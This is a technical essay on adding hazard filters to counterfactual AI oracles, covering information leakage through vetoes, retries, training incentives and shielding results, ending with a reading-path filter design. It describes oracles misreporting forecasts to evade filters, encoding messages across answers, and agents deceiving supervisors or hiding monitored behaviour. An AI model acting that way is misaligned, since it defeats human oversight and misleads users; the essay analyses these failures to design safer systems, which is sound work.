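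Three bits are too few to persuade anyone of much, but they add up over many questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss this problem for their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers its designers consider safe. If the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits and split a 10-bit answer between two such oracles, each half may be safe alone while the combination is dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider several oracles safe only if each one's answer and reward are settled before the next question. Twenty vetoes with seven reason codes could carry almost as much information as twenty 3-bit messages. An oracle might have a reason to spread a message over twenty questions if it cares about later rewards, which an episodic oracle does not.

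Most of the information that leaks through a veto leaks without any scheming. Database privacy researchers found this problem when they built auditors that refuse any query whose answer would expose someone's data. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example with three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and learns it is 15. She then asks for the largest number, and the auditor refuses. The answer would expose the numbers only if all three were 5, so the refusal reveals all of them. According to *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, attackers could use such refusals to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database, even with some auditors that earlier work had recommended.

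The laboratory's filter has the same weakness. It stops any yield forecast above 48, so a user who knows the rule and receives a veto notice learns that the oracle probably forecast a high yield.

The remedy in the database literature is simulatable auditing, in which the auditor decides whether to refuse using only the queries and the answers already given. The user knows these too, so she could have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it. The nearest equivalent for an oracle is to screen the question before the oracle answers. The refusal then doesn't depend on the oracle's answer, so the oracle cannot use it as a signal. A question screen can reduce the number of vetoes, but it can't replace the filter because it can't catch a dangerous answer to a harmless-looking question.

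### How news of a veto can change the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument that the oracle will answer honestly requires 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E). If vetoed answers are scored, the same condition must hold for them, and it won't hold if people hear about the veto. The answer determines whether the filter acts, and news of a veto changes what people do, which changes F.

Suppose a company's profit has a standard deviation of 4 around the oracle's forecast when no news about the forecast gets out. News that a filter has withheld the forecast halts trading and cuts the standard deviation to 1 without changing the mean. This news gets out whenever the filter withholds an answer. The score is S = 10 − (F − o)², where F is the forecast and o is the actual profit, and the erasure rate is 0.01. An honest forecast that passes the filter has an expected reward of 0.01 × (10 − 16) = −0.06. If the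 oracle adds an alarming sentence to the same forecast, the filter withholds it and the expected reward is 10 − 1 = 9.

If people had not reacted to the veto, the vetoed forecast would have earned 10 − 16 = −6, and the oracle would have avoided the filter. So the public reaction alone reverses the incentive. Although no one reads the forecast, the oracle gains by making the world more predictable, which erasure was supposed to prevent. It would trigger the filter even if that required an error of about 3 in its forecast.

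News of a veto can also make a forecast come true. Suppose another company will make a profit of 20 if nobody hears anything, and the filter stops any forecast below 10 because it could cause a panic. The veto notice causes the panic anyway, and the profit falls to 8. The oracle can be right in two ways. If it answers 20, the answer passes the filter, and in an erased episode the profit is 20. If it answers 8, the filter stops the answer, and the notice brings the profit down to 8. With the same scoring rule and a variance of 4 in both cases, the expected reward is 0.06 for answering 20 and 6 for answering 8.

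Heitzig's analysis allows for this kind of effect because it treats a refusal to answer as an output with its own consequences. In the worked version of the startup example, silence leaves the founder with a 0.4 chance of success. If the oracle then announced 0.4, and kept announcing the chance that its previous announcement had produced, the forecasts would settle at 0.1. They would have settled at 0.9 if silence had left her with a chance above the tipping point of 0.8. Heitzig suggests treating the reaction to a refusal as a baseline in which people have no information. This suits an erasure, which depends on a random draw, better than a veto, which people can interpret.

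Keeping the veto out of the reward formula is not enough to remove the incentive to trigger the filter. Suppose engineers run the filter on every answer, including the erased ones, and publish its verdicts, while the reward stays at I_E · S. In the trading example, an honest forecast then earns 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 if it triggers the filter and −0.06 if it passes, which slightly favours triggering. A reading-path filter avoids this because it produces no verdict to leak in an erased episode.

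### One notice or two

When no answer arrives, the designers can show users the same notice ("no answer is available") for erasures and vetoes, or a different one for each.

A shared notice hides vetoes among erasures, but poorly if vetoes are common. With an erasure rate of 1% and a filter that stops 0.5% of the answers it inspects, vetoes account for 0.495% of episodes and about a third of missing answers. On subjects where the filter stops one answer in ten, about nine in ten missing answers are vetoes, so the notice hides vetoes least well where a hazard is most likely. Raising the erasure rate to 5% would cut the overall share from a third to about 9%, but users would lose five times as many answers to erasure.

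The shared notice also affects the forecasts, because people in an erased episode may react to a hazard that isn't there. In the panic example, profit falls from 20 to 8 when investors are sure that the filter has stopped a forecast. If they think there is a one-third chance that it has, and profit falls by a third as much, the profit in erased episodes is 16. An honest oracle will then report 16, which is the profit when investors are mildly alarmed, and few users would think to ask for that figure.

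With separate notices, people in an erased episode know that their answer was withheld at random, so the forecast describes a world in which people are calmer. But a user who receives a veto notice knows for certain that the filter found something. In the case of the laboratory's procedure, that knowledge may be nearly as useful to a malicious reader as the number.

Neither choice gives the oracle an incentive if the filter is a reading-path filter. In an unerased episode, the reward is already settled, so nothing users do after seeing the notice can change it. In an erased episode, the notice is the same whatever the oracle wrote. People's reaction to it may change 𝔼(F | E), but the oracle cannot influence that reaction through its answer, so it still does best by reporting 𝔼(F | E). This holds only if everything users can see in an erased episode, including how long the notice takes to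 arrive, is independent of the answer. If engineers want erasure notices to arrive as slowly as veto notices, they should use a fixed delay instead of running the filter on the erased answer and copying the time it takes.

Under a scored veto, a shared notice makes every scored episode look the same to the public, so the oracle can no longer make the world more predictable by causing a veto. It can still change how often it is scored, so the incentives from the payoff table remain.

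Separate notices seem the better default with a reading-path filter. They keep the forecasts cleaner, and someone who asked for a warning learns that one may exist. A shared notice makes sense when even the existence of a dangerous answer is sensitive, though a question screen may work even better there.

It would be better if people in an erased episode noticed nothing. One entry in Armstrong's 2019 contest comes close. The oracle picks a time at which to send its users a prepared alert, for example that their research programme is about to produce dangerous results. If an erasure occurs, no alert arrives, and the users find out only at the end of the episode, when they enter the time at which they wish they had received it. The oracle's loss is the square of the difference between that time and the one it picked. Until the alert is due, users hear nothing in either case, so they have nothing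 to react to. Someone who asks an ordinary question, by contrast, is waiting for a reply and would notice if none came. Adding a hazard filter to the alert system would be risky, because if the filter vetoed an alert, people would take the silence as a sign that all was well.

Designers could also show users something else in place of the missing answer. Hudson and Treutlein consider a counterfactual in which a simpler oracle with a fixed set of probabilities replaces the real one, partly because taking an oracle away leaves its users looking for another system to ask. Designers could adapt this by showing a basic statistical forecast after every erasure. The real oracle would then predict a world in which people had read the basic forecast, which is closer to the world in which people read its own answers. The basic forecast mustn't depend on the oracle's answer, and after a veto the designers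 would need to check that it wasn't hazardous too. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, a "no prediction" output can trigger a safe fallback policy. Because their guardrail measures harm relative to withholding the answer, it can in principle account for the damage a notice does.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose erasures happen only in its planning world, the model it uses to work out its answer, so its users would never lose an answer to an erasure. If designers added a hazard filter, every missing answer would be a veto, and users could tell this even if the notice didn't say whether the answer had been erased or vetoed.

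### Asking again after an erasure

The natural response to a missing answer is to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid it after an erasure, even if the user turns to a different oracle. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of the first and second oracles' answers. The designers want 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle reports 𝔼(F | E₁), and if it expects the user to ask again, with an independent draw, then

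𝔼(F | E₁) = ε · 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂) + (1 − ε) · 𝔼(F | E₁, not E₂)

At an erasure rate of 1%, 99% of the weight falls on a world in which people read the second answer.

The company in the experiment would make 6 if nobody read a forecast. If users may ask one more oracle after an erasure, the first oracle predicts about 7.8 instead of 6, and with two retries it predicts about 8.9. If users keep asking until they get an answer, every oracle predicts the self-confirming 10.5.

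A limited number of retries is sometimes harmless. Suppose a person will succeed unless an oracle tells her that she will fail. The last oracle in the chain bases its prediction on the assumption that nobody will read it, so it predicts success. The oracle before it assumes that she will read either that prediction or nothing, so it also predicts success, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier oracle. With unlimited retries there is no last oracle, and it is as consistent for all of them to predict failure as for all of them to predict success.

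Designers could instead ask each oracle to assume that every later answer will also be erased, but banning retries is simpler. Under that assumption, the forecast would describe a world in which a frustrated user has asked repeatedly and got nothing. At an erasure rate of 1%, even three erasures in a row happen only once in a million sequences, so the oracle would have almost no scored examples to learn from.

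It is also hard to enforce. Hudson and Treutlein expect operators to want all their questions answered, and so to ask the same question repeatedly, "possibly rephrased or refactored". Because the answers to related questions are logically connected, an answer that users see can reveal information about one that was erased. The erased answer is then scored against a world that the oracle's predictions on the subject have influenced.

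### Asking again after a veto

Under a scored veto, the ban must also cover vetoes, for the same reason. The scorer will grade the vetoed answer against an outcome that may depend on what people read next. With a reading-path filter, the oracle's reward for a vetoed answer is already fixed at zero, so asking again cannot change it. If an erasure hides the second answer, the scorer can grade it fairly as a forecast made after the news of the veto.

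If users may ask again after a veto but not after an erasure, they can work out which one happened. Using the same notice for both therefore requires using the same retry rule. Since retries after an erasure spoil the score, retries have to be banned in both cases.

Users can also get around the filter by rephrasing. A user who cannot get the yield of the risky procedure could ask for the average yield of that procedure and a harmless one, and then for the yield of the harmless one. If the answers are 36 and 20, both are below the filter's limit of 48, and the user can calculate the withheld yield as 2 × 36 − 20 = 52. Checking each new question against earlier ones helps, but no program can recognise every pair of equivalent questions in a sufficiently rich language.

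### Several oracles at once

A second answer can cause trouble even when nobody asks twice. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own answer, but accounts for people seeing the other's. If either prediction would not come true once published, the other oracle takes that into account, so the two are in equilibrium only at a self-confirming forecast.

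When two oracles make predictions for the experiment's company and their 1% erasure draws are independent, each predicts about 10.4, close to the fully self-confirming 10.5. If both use the same draw, an erasure hides both answers and each oracle predicts 6. Rival firms would have to agree to use the same draw, and any oracle outside the agreement would bring the problem back.

A scored veto makes such an agreement harder. One firm's filter may stop an answer that the other firm's filter passes, so people read the second firm's forecast while the first firm scores its own as unread. Sharing the erasure draw doesn't help, because the filters can still disagree. With reading-path filters, shared draws are enough, since both firms score their answers only when an erasure has hidden both.

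*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes the stricter view that a model needs to do more than ignore the direct consequences of its own prediction, because the prediction can also have indirect consequences through other AI systems. The paper therefore proposes asking for predictions about a world with no powerful AI systems. Hudson and Treutlein point out that nobody knows how to train an oracle on such a world, and that forecasts about it would be of little use for some purposes, such as planning how to delay the deployment of advanced AI.

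### How repeated asking selects what passes

Repeated asking can defeat a filter even if the oracle has no incentive to evade it. Suppose the filter misses 2% of hazardous answers, independently on each attempt. The probability that at least one of n hazardous answers passes is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% after 5 attempts and 64% after 50, whether one user makes all the attempts or many users make one each.

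Real attempts are not fully independent. If the oracle gives the same answer each time and the filter always treats it the same way, asking again gives the same result. Rephrasing the question makes the attempts more varied, which brings the risk closer to the calculated figure.

The selection can also make forecasts less accurate. Suppose an oracle's best estimate of a yield is 50, but randomness in how it generates answers gives its reports a standard deviation of 2. About 16% of its reports will be below 48 and pass the filter. Those reports average about 47, and a user who asks five times has a 58% chance of getting at least one. She then sees an understated forecast like one from an evading oracle, though this oracle was never rewarded for understating. Developers can cause the same effect on a larger scale if they choose between model versions by veto rate.

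### Rules for retries

For a system with a reading-path filter, these points lead to a short set of rules.

1. After an erasure, close the question until the outcome is known. Close it for every user and every oracle under the organisation's control, and include rephrasings and questions whose answers would reveal the missing one.
2. If erasures and vetoes produce the same notice, close the question after either.
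3. If the notices differ, set a limit on attempts after a veto, and count them by the quantity being forecast, across all users. With a 2% miss rate and independent attempts, two attempts give a 4% chance that a hazardous answer passes, and three give nearly 6%. A designer who wants to stay below 5% can therefore allow one retry.
4. Give each permitted retry its own erasure draw. If a retry simply inherited the first draw, it would never be scored, and an oracle that recognised it as a retry would have no reason to be accurate.
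5. Let the filter compare a new answer with the ones it has already stopped, but don't show users detailed reason codes, which would help them rephrase the question until an answer passed.
6. Where another organisation runs an oracle on the same question, agree on a shared erasure draw beforehand. Without one, treat the forecast as possibly self-confirming, even if everyone inside the organisation has followed the other rules.

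## Handling vetoed episodes in training

The payoffs worked out earlier apply to an oracle that already knows how the filter and the reward work. A real oracle would have to learn what earns reward, and what it learns depends on how the training algorithm treats an episode without a score. The algorithm can record a reward of zero and update the model as usual, or skip the update.

In an online discussion of Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, participants debated whether to give unerased episodes zero reward or skip them in training. One worried that at a low erasure rate, almost all the answers in the learner's history would be marked zero, which might mislead it so badly that it never learned the right thing. Another asked why the algorithm shouldn't skip those episodes. The first agreed that skipping would solve the problem, but said Armstrong seemed to think zero reward was equivalent to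 skipping, or at worst slowed learning. That view is nearly right for unerased episodes. But when an episode is erased and the filter would veto the answer, zero reward and skipping can teach the learner quite different things, and neither reliably teaches it honesty.

### Why the choice hardly matters for unerased episodes

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a model tries out answers and the training algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Let π(o | q) be the probability that the model gives answer o to question q. After each episode, the algorithm changes the model's parameters in proportion to

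(R − b) · ∇ log π(o | q)

where R is the reward and ∇ log π(o | q) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters makes that answer more likely. The baseline b is usually an average of recent rewards, so answers that beat the average become more likely and the rest become less likely. Averaged over all the answers the model might give, the update points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. The baseline has no effect on this average if it doesn't depend on the answer, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to one and the algorithm can't raise them all together. Its job is to reduce noise.

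An unerased episode has R = 0. Without a baseline, the update is zero, which is the same as skipping the episode. With a positive baseline, the update makes the answer slightly less likely, whatever it was. These small changes cancel out on average because the erasure draw is independent of the answer. They also add little noise if the baseline is the average over all episodes. With an average score of 6 and an erasure rate of 1%, that baseline is only 0.06.

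### How skipping can reward a veto

The cancellation fails for vetoes because the filter's decision depends on the answer. We consider only erased episodes and assume the filter sits on the output channel, so a vetoed answer never reaches the scorer. As before, V is 1 if the answer is vetoed and 0 otherwise, and S is the score.

If the algorithm records a zero for each veto, the average update follows the gradient of

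𝔼[(1 − V) · S]

This is the payoff of an unscored veto, so training pushes the oracle towards the behaviour calculated earlier, even if the oracle has no information about the filter and no plan to evade it. In the laboratory example, the filter stops any forecast above 48 and the score is 10 − (F − o)². Suppose the true expected yield is 49, the outcome has a variance of 4, and the oracle's answers scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1. If the average answer starts at 49, about 16% of answers fall below 48 by chance. These earn about 3.5 on average and the rest earn nothing, so the training algorithm makes low answers more likely. The average answer settles at about 47.9, which understates the expected yield by about 1.1.

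If the algorithm skips vetoed episodes instead, only passing answers contribute to the update, and its average per erased episode becomes

∇𝔼[(1 − V) · S] − b · ∇P(V = 0)

Skipping a vetoed episode in training is identical to recording a reward of zero if there is no baseline. If a baseline b is subtracted from the reward to reduce noise, it no longer cancels out of the expected gradient when vetoed episodes are skipped. The leftover term has the same effect as giving the oracle a reward of b for every veto.

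A common choice would be to set b to one average over all the retained episodes, 𝔼[S | V = 0]. By the quotient rule, the update then equals

P(V = 0) · ∇𝔼[S | V = 0]

so training raises the average score of the answers that pass. The oracle can raise that average by answering better, or by getting its worst questions vetoed. Suppose users ask two questions equally often, an easy one on which the oracle scores 9 and a hard one on which it scores 1. The average is 5. If the oracle learns to add an alarming phrase to its answers to the hard question, the filter removes them from the data and the average rises to 9, although neither forecast has improved.

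This process can repeat until the oracle answers only its easiest question. Suppose three equally common questions are worth 9, 6 and 1. The average starts at about 5.3, and only the question worth 1 is below it. Once the filter stops the answers to that question, the average rises to 7.5, which puts the question worth 6 below average too. Adding a constant to every score doesn't help, because the average shifts by the same amount.

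Averaging scores separately for each question removes this pressure. Suppose the oracle triggers the filter on some question with probability v. The average score of its passing answers to that question depends on what those answers are like, and doesn't change if only v changes. So the update neither rewards nor punishes a veto as such. This is consistent with the earlier proof that no fixed reward for a veto is neutral, because here the implied reward varies with the question and with the oracle's current skill.

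Engineers can estimate an average score to use as a baseline by drawing several answers to the same question after an erasure. Nobody will read any of them, so the scorer can grade all those that pass. Suppose the oracle gives eight answers, of which four pass with a score of 6 each and the filter stops four. If the software averages only the passing answers, the baseline is 6 and training on these answers doesn't change the oracle. If it counts the vetoed answers as zeros, the baseline is 3. The passing answers are then 3 above it and the vetoed ones 3 below, which teaches the oracle to evade the filter. If the passing answers had scored −4, counting the vetoed ones as zeros would teach it to trigger the filter.

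Even separate averages don't guarantee an accurate forecast. In the laboratory example, only answers below 48 receive scores, and the higher ones score better because they are closer to 49. The algorithm therefore pushes the average answer up even when it is already correct at 49, and the oracle drifts too high because it never receives the scores that would correct it. The push weakens as fewer answers pass the filter, and is less than a tenth as strong by the time the average answer reaches 50.

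### Supervised learning and the missing corrections

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* recommends supervised learning partly because it gives the oracle less opportunity to exploit its reward. Supervised learning moves the oracle's output towards the true outcome instead of trying out answers to see which score best, so it can't reinforce an answer for avoiding a bad score through a veto. Engineers can therefore drop vetoed episodes from training without rewarding the oracle for being vetoed.

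Vetoed episodes create a gap in the corrections. Suppose the true yield is always 50, the oracle starts by answering 40, and each scored episode closes a tenth of the remaining error. The answer rises to 41, then 41.9, and reaches about 48.15 after 16 scored episodes. The filter then vetoes the answer, so the scorer never receives it again and it stays at 48.15.

Users lose little here, since the filter would have withheld the correct answer too. They lose more if the laboratory changes its procedure and the true yield falls to 20. The oracle will then keep answering 48.15, the filter will keep blocking that answer, and users will never get the harmless forecast of 20.

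An answer can also get stuck by chance. Suppose the expected yield is 47.5, which should pass, and individual outcomes vary around it with a standard deviation of 2. Because the oracle moves its answer a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, the answer varies around 47.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.46. On average, it will cross 48 within a few dozen scored episodes and then be stuck.

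In these examples, whether data is missing depends on the answer. Erasure leaves far more answers unscored than the filter does, but it picks them at random. A teacher who marks a random tenth of a pupil's homework will find the pupil's usual mistakes, while one who never marks an answer above 48 will leave every mistake above 48 uncorrected, however much homework the pupil hands in. Statisticians can often correct a skewed sample by giving extra weight to underrepresented kinds of case, but they need at least a few cases of each kind, and a filter with a fixed threshold leaves no scored cases of the kind it vetoes.

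The gap is less severe if the oracle samples its answers. Suppose it assigns probabilities to several chemical compounds, names one at random according to those probabilities, and learns from the true compound whenever the one it named passes the filter. If the true compound is the hazardous one, the oracle still learns in episodes where it names another. As it becomes more confident in the true compound, it names it more often and learns more slowly, but no single episode ends its learning.

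A shared network can also escape, since training on one question changes its answers to others. But the direction of that change depends on which questions remain in the data, and a network trained only on the outcomes of low-yield procedures has little basis for predicting high yields.

Inventing a label for a vetoed episode is worse than leaving the label missing. If the software records a yield of 0 for each vetoed episode, an answer of 48.15 drops to about 43.3 at the next update and then climbs back over the next 12 updates. Readers would see forecasts between 43 and 48 for a quantity that is actually 50, so the default value of 0 would cause the oracle to evade the filter much of the time.

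Training can also favour vetoes in a subtler way, without rewarding them. In the discussion under the post on online supervised learning, one participant imagines an algorithm that scrambles a model's parameters after every failed episode and leaves them alone after every success. If it runs for long enough, it should produce a model that keeps succeeding in later episodes, even though each update depends only on the current episode. Another participant suggests a general test: whether a model with a given property is more likely to come out of the training process. Skipping updates on vetoed episodes does poorly on this test, because scored episodes keep changing the parameters that produce passing answers while parameters that produce vetoed answers stay as they are, so vetoes can accumulate.

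### What happened when shields overrode actions

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have faced a similar problem with robots and games. A safety mechanism between the agent and the world replaces any dangerous action with a safe one, and the researchers must then decide what to tell the agent.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, called the mechanism a shield and computed it in advance from formal safety rules and a simplified model of the environment. They described two ways to handle an overridden action in training, either punishing the agent for it or giving the agent the reward that the replacement action earned. If the agent gets the replacement's reward, its best policy may well include dangerous choices, because the shield always turns them into safe ones. Punishment doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop making those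 choices, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

Tests of shields covered several tasks, including one in which a simulated robot had to visit coloured regions of a grid in order. On a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, the robot found the best path only when it submitted a ranking of three actions, the shield picked the highest-ranked safe one, and the robot was not punished for corrections. With punishments, or with only one action submitted at a time, it learned a worse path. In a driving simulation, a shielded car without punishments learned faster than an unshielded one and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end.

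When the filter vetoes an oracle's forecast, training could credit the oracle with the score of the basic statistical forecast that replaces it. This is better than a fixed reward in one respect. Under a proper scoring rule, the oracle never expects another forecast to score better than its own honest one, so it can't gain by getting the filter to veto an honest answer that would otherwise pass. But it still gains by misreporting to avoid a veto. If it expects a yield of 50 and the basic forecast is 30, a veto gives it the score for an error of 20, while a false report of 48 that passes the filter gives it the score for an error of only 2.

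Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared what agents learned from four kinds of feedback. They trained five algorithms on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor drone, with ten random seeds each. When the safety mechanism replaced an action, they did one of the following:

- credited the agent's own action with the reward that the replacement earned;
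- did the same but subtracted a penalty;
- credited only the replacement, so that the agent learned nothing directly about its own proposal;
- used both the penalised proposal and the replacement as training data.

The differences were large for PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm. The figures below come from test episodes with the trained drone, in runs where the mechanism replaced each dangerous action with a random safe one. The intervention rate is the share of steps on which it replaced an action. One version of PPO chose from a continuous range of actions, and the other chose from a fixed list.

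| Feedback after an override | Intervention rate, continuous | Intervention rate, fixed list | Mean reward, continuous | Mean reward, fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own action, replacement's reward | 0.23 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.13 |
| Own action, with penalty | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −0.11 |
| Replacement only | 0.86 | 0.82 | −0.43 | −0.42 |
| Penalised action and replacement | 0.41 | 0.32 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

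When the PPO agent learned only about replacement actions, the mechanism still had to override its proposals on more than 80% of steps. This is the closest experimental parallel to skipping vetoed answers, since in both cases the learner gets no feedback on rejected proposals. The parallel is loose because PPO also had to learn from actions it hadn't chosen, and Krasowski and colleagues think this mismatch explains much of the damage. TD3, an algorithm designed to learn from other policies' actions, did slightly better with replacements only than under the penalty, needing interventions on 7% of steps rather than 13%.

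Penalties gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions on average across the five algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend using them where possible. Alshiekh and colleagues found the opposite on their 15 × 9 grid, so even within robotics the best feedback depends on the task.

The recommendation is also unsafe to apply to an oracle. Krasowski and colleagues use a safety check that never passes a dangerous action, though it may reject a safe one. An agent can therefore avoid the penalty only by acting safely, so a falling intervention rate is a good sign. A hazard filter for text or numbers can pass dangerous answers as well as reject safe ones, so a falling veto rate could mean that the oracle has become more harmless or that it has learned to get past the filter. Learners trained against a monitor have sometimes learned to hide the behavior it looks for instead of stopping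 that behavior. Krasowski and colleagues warn that penalties might fail in other settings if agents find ways to exploit the reward.

More recent work often removes dangerous actions before the agent chooses, which avoids the question of how to credit an override. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this for small grid worlds. Its software builds a formal model of the environment, computes the shield once before training, and trains a PPO agent that can choose only the actions the shield allows. The tasks include reaching a goal on slippery ground next to lava and avoiding an adversary. The shield accounts for the adversary's worst-case behavior, so the agent doesn't have to learn to avoid the adversary by trial and error.

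For an oracle, the equivalent would be an answer box that accepts no number above 48. An oracle that expected 50 would then enter 48, the closest answer available, and there would be no veto to show that the limit had affected the forecast. An oracle that can't give the true number has no other correct answer, whereas a robot kept out of the lava can take another safe route to the same goal.

### Interruptions

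Some researchers have looked for learners that ignore the safety mechanism, which is what a designer wants from an oracle. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied agents that an overseer sometimes interrupts by temporarily substituting a fixed policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) reports that this work showed that Q-learning and a modified version of another algorithm, Sarsa, ignore interruptions, but ordinary Sarsa does not. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from what happens when the agent takes it, and assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action later.

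Langlois and Everitt extended this result to many other ways of changing an agent's actions and tested it in a small world with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to perform a task in a simulation or in reality. In the simulation, it earns 0 for doing the task honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earns 2 for doing the task honestly and 3 for exploiting the flaw. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

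Each algorithm produced the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw in both places, and was repeatedly caught. One version of Sarsa did the same. Another chose the simulation, where no supervisor would intervene, and exploited the flaw there. An evolution strategy, which tests variations of a whole policy and favours those that earn more, learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. It earned the most reward by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that kept getting caught are preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

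The test didn't include policy gradients, but a policy-gradient oracle that receives zero reward for a vetoed episode belongs in the same category as the evolution strategy. Both optimize the reward that the whole policy earns with the safety mechanism in place, so both can learn to get past it.

The proof that Q-learning ignores interference does not cover a hazard filter with a fixed threshold. It requires the agent to experience every action in every situation repeatedly, including the actions that the overseer sometimes blocks. A filter with a fixed threshold blocks the same answers every time, so a Q-learning oracle would never learn what they were worth and would keep its initial estimates. It would go on giving vetoed answers if those estimates were high, and avoid them, even honest ones, if they were low.

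Ignoring interference causes problems in other settings. Langlois and Everitt also ran two tests from earlier work, one in which an agent could disable its own off switch and one in which it could drink whisky that made its later movements erratic. Some algorithms left the off switch alone and some avoided the whisky, but none did both. The problem matters less for an oracle that answers one question and then stops, because it has no later actions for a veto to disrupt.

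### Episodes that end early

Imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert, has a closer match to the zero-reward problem. In a popular method called GAIL, a second network scores how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the expert's, and that score serves as the reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) showed that the standard reward formulas contain hidden biases that can stop the agent from imitating the best expert. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains that these biases arise partly because the software implicitly treats all reward after the end of an episode as zero.

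An agent that earns a positive reward at every step learns to keep the episode going, because ending it forfeits the remaining rewards. If every reward is negative, the agent learns to finish quickly to stop the losses. For example, if each step earns +1 and each future step counts for 99% of the one before, an endless episode is worth about 100, compared with 0 for stopping. If each step earns −1, it is worth about −100. An agent may therefore survive for a long time, or reach its goal quickly, without having learned anything from the expert.

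An unscored veto has the same effect within a single question, which is why the zero point mattered so much in the payoffs.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* removes the bias by adding a special state that the agent enters when an episode ends, and learning a reward for that state as for any other. This works because the expert's recordings show when episodes ought to end. A counterfactual oracle has no recordings of an expert deciding when an answer ought to trigger a filter. Engineers could learn a reward for vetoes from the oracle's own scores, but learning one value for all questions would again give every veto a fixed reward. Learning a value for each question from its passing answers would amount to using the separate averages, which drift upward.

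### Putting safety into the reward for the answer

OpenAI has taken a different approach with its chat models, making safety part of the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes this training as replacing a sharp boundary between questions the model answers and questions it refuses. The reward penalises an unsafe answer in proportion to how severe the harm could be, and it credits both direct help and indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safer alternative. In OpenAI's own comparisons, including one between GPT-5 and o3, the new training made answers to dual-use questions safer, reduced the severity of the remaining failures and made the models much more helpful.

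A proportional penalty would still distort an oracle's forecasts, though less abruptly than a fixed one. Suppose the oracle expects a yield of 50 and, in erased episodes only, loses one point of reward for each unit its forecast is above 48. Its best answer is then 49.5. If the penalty is four times as steep, its best answer is 48, which a filter with a threshold of 48 would not block.

The larger difference is that a chat model can give a partial answer, while an oracle that must report one number can't. A chat model asked about a dangerous procedure can explain the general principle and leave out the steps, and its answer is still true. Designers could let the oracle choose between an exact figure and a range, so that "above 40" counted as an honest answer. But they would then need a scoring rule for ranges, and the safety penalty would still influence which range the oracle chose.

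*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between refusing and answering but tries to make refusals more explanatory and constructive. This approach suits an oracle better, provided that separate software writes the explanation after a veto and the explanation does not affect the oracle's reward.

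## Keeping the veto out of the reward

No fixed reward makes an oracle indifferent to a veto, and neither giving zero reward nor skipping updates reliably teaches it to be honest. But a veto can distort the oracle's answers only if it affects the reward, the outcome that the scorer uses, or the choice of training data. Several designs prevent these effects. The simplest only changes the order in which the software runs, so a builder should try it first and add the others where it is not enough.

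### Filtering after the reward is settled

For a question q, software with a reading-path filter could run like this:

```
o = oracle(q)                      # the oracle commits to an answer
erased = random_draw() < ε         # the draw never looks at o

if erased:
    show_users(erasure_notice)     # same notice and delay, whatever o is
    f = wait_for_outcome(q)
    reward = S(f, o)               # every erased answer gets a score
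    train(oracle, q, o, reward)
else:
    reward = 0
    shut_down(oracle)              # the episode is over for the oracle
    if hazard_filter(q, o) == "pass":
        show_users(o)
    else:
        show_users(veto_notice)
```

The filter goes into a gap that the design by Armstrong and O'Rourke already contains, between the shutdown and the reading.

The filter has not run at either of the two points where the program sets the reward, so the reward is still I_E · S. The draw does not depend on the answer, so P(E | o) = ε. In an erased episode, users see the same notice whatever the oracle wrote, so 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E). The original argument for honesty therefore still applies, however strict or erratic the filter is, and engineers can replace the filter at any time without changing the oracle's reward for an answer.

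The design assumes that nothing after the shutdown affects training, an assumption that is easy to break by accident. For example, a security team might scan the stored answers every night and delete any that look dangerous. If it deletes an erased answer before the outcome arrives, the scorer never grades that answer, and the company has created an unscored veto. Fine-tuning the oracle on the answers that users saw has a similar effect, because that collection excludes vetoed answers.

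If designers keep the veto out of the reward, they can't use it to train the oracle to avoid hazardous answers. The scorer's storage will also contain some hazardous answers that no filter has inspected.

### Tracing the veto on a diagram

A short program is easy to check by eye, but a working system also has logs, dashboards and retraining jobs, any of which might carry the filter's verdict somewhere it shouldn't go. A causal influence diagram helps a reviewer look for such routes. It shows the agent's decision as a square, its reward as a diamond and everything else as circles. A solid arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

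*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* represents the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, which has two copies of the world that share background causes. A reviewer can build this network and add the filter in five steps.

1. Draw a square O for the answer, with a dotted arrow from the question, and a diamond R for the reward.
2. Draw two circles for the outcome: F for the world in which people may read the answer, and F_E for the world in which an erasure hides it. Anything that affects both, such as the weather, gets an arrow to each.
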